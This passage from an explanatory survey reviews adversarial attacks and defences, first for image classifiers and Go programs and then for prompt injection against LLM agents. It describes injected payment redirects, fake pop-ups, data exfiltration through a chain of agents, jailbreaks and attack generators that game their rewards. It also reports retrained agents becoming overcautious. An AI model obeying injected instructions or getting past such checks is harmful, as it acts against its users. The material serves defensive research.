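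Adversarial training runs the same loop while the model is still learning. At every step, the program attacks the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. The goal is low adversarial risk instead of low ordinary risk.

The training program has to generate new attacks at every step, because each step changes the weights and the old attacks no longer fit them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with ten rounds of attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

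Adversarial training gives a model some real robustness. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network that Aleksander Mądry's group presented in 2018 has 87.14% and 44.04%. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points lower, which is the kind of trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data. It also still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack. But 44% was a good result for 2018, because most of the competing figures turned out to be wrong.

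### Defences that hide the gradient

A gradient-based attack uses the gradient of a network's scores to choose how to change an image's pixels, so a defense that removes the gradient can make a network look robust when it isn't. Suppose a network's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 1.00, and each round of the attack cuts this lead by 0.03. After 40 rounds the lead is −0.20, and the network classifies the image as a cat. If the designer rounds the lead to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters the rounded number. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. It stays close to the original image, and the tester records the image as robust. But the rounding barely moves the boundary between dogs and cats. The network still misclassifies the altered image from before, and an attacker can find that image by leaving out the rounding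 when computing the gradient.

A surprising number of published defences worked like this, often without their designers noticing. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers in 2018 that claimed robustness against an adversary with white-box access but offered no proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. (The designers of one of the six had proposed it as a way to detect and study adversarial examples, not as a full defence.)

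| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of on/off switches | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, strongest version (ImageNet) | Rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
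| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Redraws the picture to look more like the training data | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten switches turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Because each switch is either on or off, it has no slope from which to compute a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but replaced the switches with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The result was slightly wrong at each round but accurate enough for the attack to work over many rounds. For defences that alter the image at random, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, so they averaged it over many runs. The paper that proposed random resizing had called an attack on a larger set of random patterns "computationally impossible". PixelDefend processes the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large,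 and Athalye and colleagues solved this by using a simpler approximation of the chain.

Training against a weak attack can also undermine a good defence. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under an attack fitted to the defence. Adversarial training alone gets about 50%. The combined model did worse because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model was never trained against a strong one.

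In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full knowledge of the model left it at 80%. Extra knowledge can't make a competent attacker worse, so the second attack must have been faulty. According to Athalye and colleagues, other warning signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds errors where the gradient attack finds none, that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or that accuracy stays above zero when the changes are unlimited, even though the attacker could then substitute a completely different picture.

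They warned that these signs might not catch every case. Many researchers still used them as a pass-or-fail test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks while its robustness still comes from hidden gradients.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

The obvious remedy is for designers to attack their own defences with methods fitted to them. Hardly any did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report these proportions in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They also tested thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and got past every one using existing techniques. Often, the designers had reused an attack fitted to an earlier defence without refitting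 it to their own.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to hide the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest values (the top 10% in the strongest version) and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined the defense with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues sampled 20,000 random points around the image and averaged their gradients, which smooths out the abrupt changes and recovers the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0.16%, far lower than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

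Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to images. The idea is that the network will still recognise an ordinary photograph of a dog after some noise, but will tend to change its classification of an adversarial example. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. That figure applied to existing attacks, which produce images either very close to the boundary between classes or abnormally far past it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the network's scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, even under added noise. The detector then caught none of the altered images, though it still flagged some ordinary photographs by mistake.

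Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, but they had picked papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. They also counted a defence as circumvented if its accuracy fell substantially below the claim, even if it stayed above zero. But they reported on every paper they had picked, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked. The papers had all passed review at the field's most selective venues. Someone choosing a defence from the conference proceedings to protect a product in 2020 would have had good reason to distrust the accuracy claimed in the abstract.

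Using several defences at once doesn't help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including some designed to complement each other, and defeated them with small changes to the images. An attacker who knows the components can search for an image that gets past all of them.

### A standard attack and its blind spot

Results can't be compared if every paper runs its own test, so the RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow the gradient, one looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses no gradient, which guards against defenses that hide the gradient in the simplest ways. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robustness figures in the original publications. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026,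 according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, so a fixed set of attacks cannot replace one. The people who run the leaderboard know this and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. MeanSparse, an add-on that modifies a network after adversarial training, shows why they need these submissions. Researchers have applied it to three of the best models.

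| Model | Robust accuracy without the add-on | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another leading CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The last row comes from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. In all three cases, the add-on appears to give a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack, the standard test, but a small loss when somebody applies the smooth-approximation trick from 2018. A gain of that size under AutoAttack therefore means little until somebody has tested the add-on with an attack adapted to it.

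### What data and compute have bought

With that caution, robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved. These are the models that held the record, each with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for it.

| Year | What went into the model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
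| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of the gain came with more data, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues suggests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related problem, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then falls. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and adding computer-generated images in the same style can delay this decline for a long time.

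Clean accuracy has recovered as well. The leader is only about one point below the ordinary network in the same table, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at close to 100%. It is hard to know how much of that remaining gap is due to robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) tries to measure this, but cautions that the most accurate models often have different designs, which may account for part of the gap.

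The 2024 model still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026. *VanillaBench*, published a month later, counted 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 table, none of them published after 2024. Researchers may not have found a better method since then, or they may have stopped submitting their models, but the table doesn't show which.

ImageNet is harder because it has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Researchers usually halve the attacker's budget to 4/255 for it. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein pointed out that most work on adversarial training had used small images and older network designs, and they developed a training scheme for newer designs. They compared about twenty models and found robust accuracy of roughly 30% to 56%, with their own at the top.

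Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the 2024 CIFAR-10 model, wanted to know how far this could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the loss would be

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are estimated constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what would remain if both were unlimited.

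The formula implied that earlier record holders had been too large for the amount of data they trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same compute, beat a previous record holder with 267 million by about one point. This counts slightly against the idea that robust networks fail mainly because they are too small, although the formula also favours larger networks as training compute grows.

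The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record model took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of hundreds of millions, from one family of networks and one training method. The exponent therefore deserves little weight, but it seems safe to conclude that enlarging the current method won't be enough to solve the problem.

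The limit of 90% can be explained by attacks that change what an image shows. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and they often failed too. In some images the attack had erased the object, and in others it had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. If people labelled every test image outside those 2,629 correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the level where the formula flattens out. Without the invalid images, the model scores 79.49% and people about 96%.

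The close match between the two figures may be partly luck, because three colleagues are a small sample and the attack targeted the network, not them. But the invalid images are still a problem for the test. An adversarial example must, by definition, keep its true label, and the standard budget was supposed to guarantee that. To fool a robust network, the attack has to change what the picture shows, and a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that.

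### Guarantees from random noise

Every robust accuracy given so far is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. A certified defence provides a proven lower limit. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one verified model, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The best attack reduces the model's accuracy to 32.64%, so a better one could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. However, the model's accuracy on unmodified images is only 44.73%.

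Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks. It takes an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, and asks the network for a label. It does this many times and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an adversary must move the image to change that answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, the answer can't change within a distance of

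R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Distance here is Euclidean: square the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up the squares and take the root.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a round cloud of points centred on the image. The network answers "dog" in 99% of the cloud, and the adversary wants to shift the cloud until "dog" loses its majority. The shift needed is smallest when the other 1% all lies beyond a flat boundary on one side. For exactly 1% of the cloud to lie beyond it, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the centre. The adversary must therefore move the centre at least that far to change half of the votes, and farther if the 1% is arranged in any other way.

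The random defences that Athalye and colleagues broke made the gradient hard to compute, whereas the proof here holds even if the adversary knows everything about the network and the noise. The guarantee is still statistical, because nobody can measure p exactly. Being 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99 takes at least 688 runs that all give the same label, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001, while an ordinary classifier needs only one run.

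A distance of 1.16 allows an adversary to turn one pixel value from black to white, which the 8/255 budget forbids. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, which is outside the guarantee. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is about a third of one brightness step per value. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes of budget with other kinds of noise, along with several negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

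### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

The image networks were never clearly better than people at seeing, so one could hope that more skilled systems would be more robust. The game of Go is a good test of this. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far above human level. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations and becomes superhuman when it examines about 64 positions per move.

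*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The adversary plays poorly in general and loses to amateurs.

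The attack on the Go program KataGo works mainly by getting it to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo apparently misjudges whether circular groups are safe, and does not defend them until it is too late. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs. The defense is easy to explain to a beginner.

The weakness therefore looks easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The second was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The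 researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examines per move | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
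| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The practice positions worked well against the original adversary. The new adversaries mostly used rings again, but made them larger or arranged the stones inside differently, changes a person hardly notices. The 91% result came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. Training that adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

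The defences did make attacks require more compute. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, and more training didn't help it. The adversary that won 42% at the highest level of search used about a quarter as much compute as its victim. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks might change the outcome. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate, which searches for situations that a game-playing program handles badly without training an adversary.

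Several of the usual explanations for poor robustness don't apply to Go. A player doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to be robust, the adversary can only make legal moves, and KataGo has trained against an opponent since its first game. But that opponent was always a copy of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused its weakness. A program that never builds rings of stones against itself gets little training in judging them.

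### What small-perturbation tests leave out

The Go adversary has no perturbation budget. It steers the game towards positions that KataGo plays badly. Most people who attack real systems have no such budget either. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, and somebody who puts stickers on a road sign doesn't need them to be invisible. The budget of 8/255 exists mainly so that researchers can assume the label stays the same without having anyone check.

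Even for small changes to an image, a classifier's measured robustness depends on how the size of the change is measured. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against changes bounded under one measure gives only limited protection against changes bounded under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three measures of distance and found failures that did not appear under the usual one.

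The tests also ignore the time, money and risk an attack involves. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is a sensible rule for comparing networks, since the computer can simply run for longer. It doesn't suit a deployed system, where the attacker may have to pay for each attempt or may get caught. The attack on k-winners-take-all computed 20,000 gradients in each of 100 steps, or two million for a single picture. An attacker who could only send pictures to an online service would have no access to gradients, and would probably lose the account long before making two million attempts.

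## Laboratory tests of language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A developer can turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as an e-mail account, a web browser or a bank's payment system, so that a program carries out the actions the model writes down. If the agent reads its owner's e-mail, anyone who can e-mail the owner can add text to the model's input. Unlike the adversary in the image tests, the sender is not limited by a perturbation budget and can write anything.

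### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. Once the agent opens the file, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the file's contents as one sequence of tokens. If somebody has added a sentence to the file asking for payment to a different account, the model processes it with the same weights as the user's request. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers put markers around each part and train the model to favour the user's request, which makes the agent less likely to obey the file, but no code prevents it from doing so.

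SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the name to the database separately. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data, so the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with authority that an outsider can talk into misusing that authority.

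Refusal is the right response to a jailbreak, where the user is the adversary and wants output that the developer trained the model to refuse. Refusing to read suspicious files doesn't solve prompt injection, because the user is innocent and the file still contains information the agent needs, such as the amount to pay. A good agent has to use that amount and ignore the injected instruction.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data by adding an unrelated request, once among the instructions and once in the data. A model that separates them well carries out the request only when it is among the instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation, and *ASIDE* (2025) applied the test to 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs.

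Most tests of agents use a simulated office. The best-known one, AgentDojo, combines 97 user tasks involving e-mail, chat, banking and travel with 35 attacker goals to produce 949 attacked tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent follows the injected instructions. Tests also need to report task success, the share in which the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

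AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of prompt injections, and a defence that stops those may fail against new ones, just as many image defences failed against new attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

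### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most direct defence, retrains the agent to finish the user's task despite injections that have hijacked it before. The developer needs thousands of these injections, too many to write by hand, so a second language model writes them. Reinforcement learning trains this second model with a reward of 1 for each injection that hijacks the agent and 0 for each that fails. The developer keeps every successful injection for retraining the agent.

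He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that retraining an agent on a larger collection of attacks can protect it less than retraining it on a smaller one. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer hijacked the agent on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working injections, while PISmith hijacked it on 68.75% and collected 7,132. He and colleagues retrained one copy of the agent on each collection, then attacked both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three methods that neither copy had seen. The most successful of these methods hijacked the copy trained on the smaller collection in 27.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on the larger one in 47.5%. The 40 tasks were hard cases, because simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected agent on them, as Help Net Security's *Your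 AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes.

The likely reason is that PISmith's collection contained many copies of a few tricks. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn the full reward by repeating it on task after task. Both generators have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their generator satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. If there are ten ways to hijack an agent and the collection has 7,000 versions of two of them, training on it leaves the agent vulnerable to the other eight.

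To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out names and account numbers. They boiled the descriptions down to a list of basic techniques and had a language model grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. They then built their own generator, which gets an extra reward for each injection of

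(1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) × (1 − how fully known techniques explain it)

A reworded old trick or a new text that fails adds almost nothing to a list's score. This generator's list scored about 0.60. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks on which the best of the three unseen attacks hijacked the retrained agent.

| Agent and method of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
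|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, by reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, by imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Of the first two collections, PISmith's was the larger for both agents, and it gave the worse result in three of the four rows. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. The gap is eight tasks in the first row but only one or two in the others, so almost all the evidence that a larger collection does harm comes from one comparison. It is safer to conclude that PISmith's 2,850 additional attacks on Qwen3-4B didn't help. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of all and gave the best result in every row, so size isn't a problem in itself. PIPETTE's results are also reasonably good evidence that variety helps, though the collections differ in size and in how He and colleagues sampled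 them, and nobody has checked the language model's grades against human judgement.

Retraining can also make an agent overcautious. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama-8B's success on clean tasks from 40.21% to 15.46%, probably because the agent learned to stop whenever a document contained anything phrased as a command. Training by reward has a related weakness. The agent gets zero both for obeying the attacker and for giving up, so the score does not distinguish between the two mistakes.

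He and colleagues therefore scored each token the agent wrote. During training they know exactly where the injection is, so they can compute how likely the same agent would be to write that token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it:

token score = log (probability if told to ignore / probability if told to obey)

Tokens with positive scores belong to the user's task, and training reinforces them. The full method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B trained with the full method finished 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it finished before any retraining.

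Attackers who could rewrite each injection about 250 times, using the agent's responses as feedback, hijacked the retrained agents on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which the same attack had hijacked on 92.5% of the tasks before retraining. The improvement is large, but the attacks weren't especially strong, because a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote them without instructions tailored to this defence. A determined attacker could therefore expect to hijack GPT-OSS-20B on at least 10% of the tasks.

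### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A developer who can't retrain the model can put a filter around it. The simplest filters only change the prompt, for example by labeling outside text as untrusted or by repeating the user's request after it. Labeling made almost no difference against an injection disguised with fake conversation markers, which hijacked Qwen3-4B in 45.71% of tasks with the label and 46.19% without it.

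A detector is a separate classifier that reads each document before the agent does and discards it if it looks like an attack. One detector, PromptGuard, cut the attack success rate of the same disguised injection to 0.24%. But it threw out the data along with the injection, and the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. It was much less effective against some other injections, one of which still succeeded in 31.19% of tasks.

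Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried rewriting documents instead of discarding them. Their filter, the Sanitizer, is a language model that receives the user's request and each tool's output, and passes on the output without the suspicious parts. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack against a GPT-4o agent from 57.69% to 0%. The agent's success rate on clean tasks fell from 83.02% to 74.09%. The filter also had near-perfect or perfect results on two other public tests, and the lowest attack success rate of the compared defences on a third.

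Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the tests were too easy, and wrote harder attacks to show this. If the standard injection failed, they tried templates that present the injection as harmless background information. If those failed too, a language model rewrote the injection over ten rounds, using knowledge of the defence and feedback from it. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, this got through the Sanitizer 30% of the time. It got through PromptArmor, a rival defence with a previously reported attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, 75.5% of the time.

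The tests also have more basic faults. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite data the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker. One task counts as failed if the agent sends two messages when the scoring program expects exactly one. Repairing such faults raised task success under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, even without a defence. Agent Security Bench, another common test, gives the agent the attacker's tools whether or not the agent chose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 73.58% to 9.25%. Published figures can therefore be too high or too low.

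In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 web pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button leads to a harmful download, a fake login form or a fake permission page, but the screen doesn't show the link's address. They tested one type of agent that sees only screenshots and another that also gets a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack counted as a success if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as typing into the fake login form, before any alarm was raised.

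Adaptive attacks, with up to ten rounds of feedback per page, succeeded on average 91.87% of the time against ten defences for the first type of agent and 91.99% against eleven for the second. These averages reveal less about adaptation than they seem to, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced that. The effect of adaptation is clearer for the few defences that did help. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of tampering, cut the success rate of the original pop-ups to 24.3% and 15.9%, but adapted pop-ups succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on image complexity, which plain borders in some of the screenshots triggered.

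Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the first type of agent and 76.7% for the second, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The attacks it stopped had not been adapted to it, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker who responds to the retraining.

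Filters have a better record against jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects. Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers in January 2025. One classifier reads the user's message and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what is allowed, focused mainly on weapons of mass destruction. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. In a public contest the following month, four participants got past all eight levels.

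The successor, from January 2026, screens every conversation with a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads question and answer together. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and about 1% extra computation. Both figures are low enough for everyday use. Some 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious vulnerability. Detecting prompt injections is harder than classifying weapons content, however. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whoever asks for them, but whether "Send the report to Anna" is an attack depends on whether it came from the user or from a web page.

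The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But they were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The extra time matters a lot if the attacker is impatient or risks losing the account, but much less if somebody can find the method once and publish it.

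### Limiting what outside text can trigger

Training and filtering both rely on a model to recognise an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, is designed to keep the agent safe even if no model does. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes.

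1. The planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and e-mails the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a malicious instruction in the notes can spoil the summary but can't send anything.
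4. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against the operator's rules. A rule might say that private notes can go only to people with permission to read them.

The planner fixed the possible actions before any outside text arrived, so no wording in the notes can add a new one. Like certified defences for images, this guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only which actions the program can take. An attacker can still influence the data, for example by getting the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number, and the defence then depends entirely on the rules in the fourth step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a company can use this protection with a model it can't retrain, because the protection comes from the surrounding software.

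He et al. ran CaMeL, filters and their own retrained agent on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The figures below are averages over five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, with 420 attacked tasks for each.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
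| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The retrained agent does best on all three measures, but only against attacks that don't adapt to it. Other results show larger drawbacks for CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a published success rate of 53.60% for CaMeL on tasks with no attack, compared with 83.02% for their unprotected GPT-4o agent, and they measured CaMeL using nearly three times the usual number of tokens.

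Some of the remaining attacks come from requests that no such design can handle. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a document, so the document is meant to determine where the money goes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation to this kind of task and the other to a scoring error, in which the agent had only quoted a hotel review. In the paper's own reruns of CaMeL, when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's contents determined which branch ran, so the attacker was back in control. CaMeL blocked every attack in these reruns when the operator's rules were switched on, but it completed far fewer tasks.

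The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinating agent that delegates work to a database agent and a messaging agent, all three protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, which the database agent and the coordinator correctly treated as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

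Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if at least one tool returns outside text, and the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they read, at least one innocent request will lead an agent to put outside text into another's instructions. Their remedy splits every message into an instruction, which the next planner reads, and a sealed container for data, which the planner can't read. The interpreter refuses to run any program that puts tool output into the instruction. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the sealed container.

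An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen seems an even worse fit, because a planner that can't see the screen can't specify where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model when it was given five plans per task and a task counted as done if any of them worked. With a single plan, it completed 28.4% of the same tasks.

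An attacker who can't add a branch to an agent's plan can still steer the agent down an existing one. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one, which took it to the attacker's site. They tried to detect the attack by comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or by asking a second model, but these checks either missed some attacks or flagged too many harmless pages.

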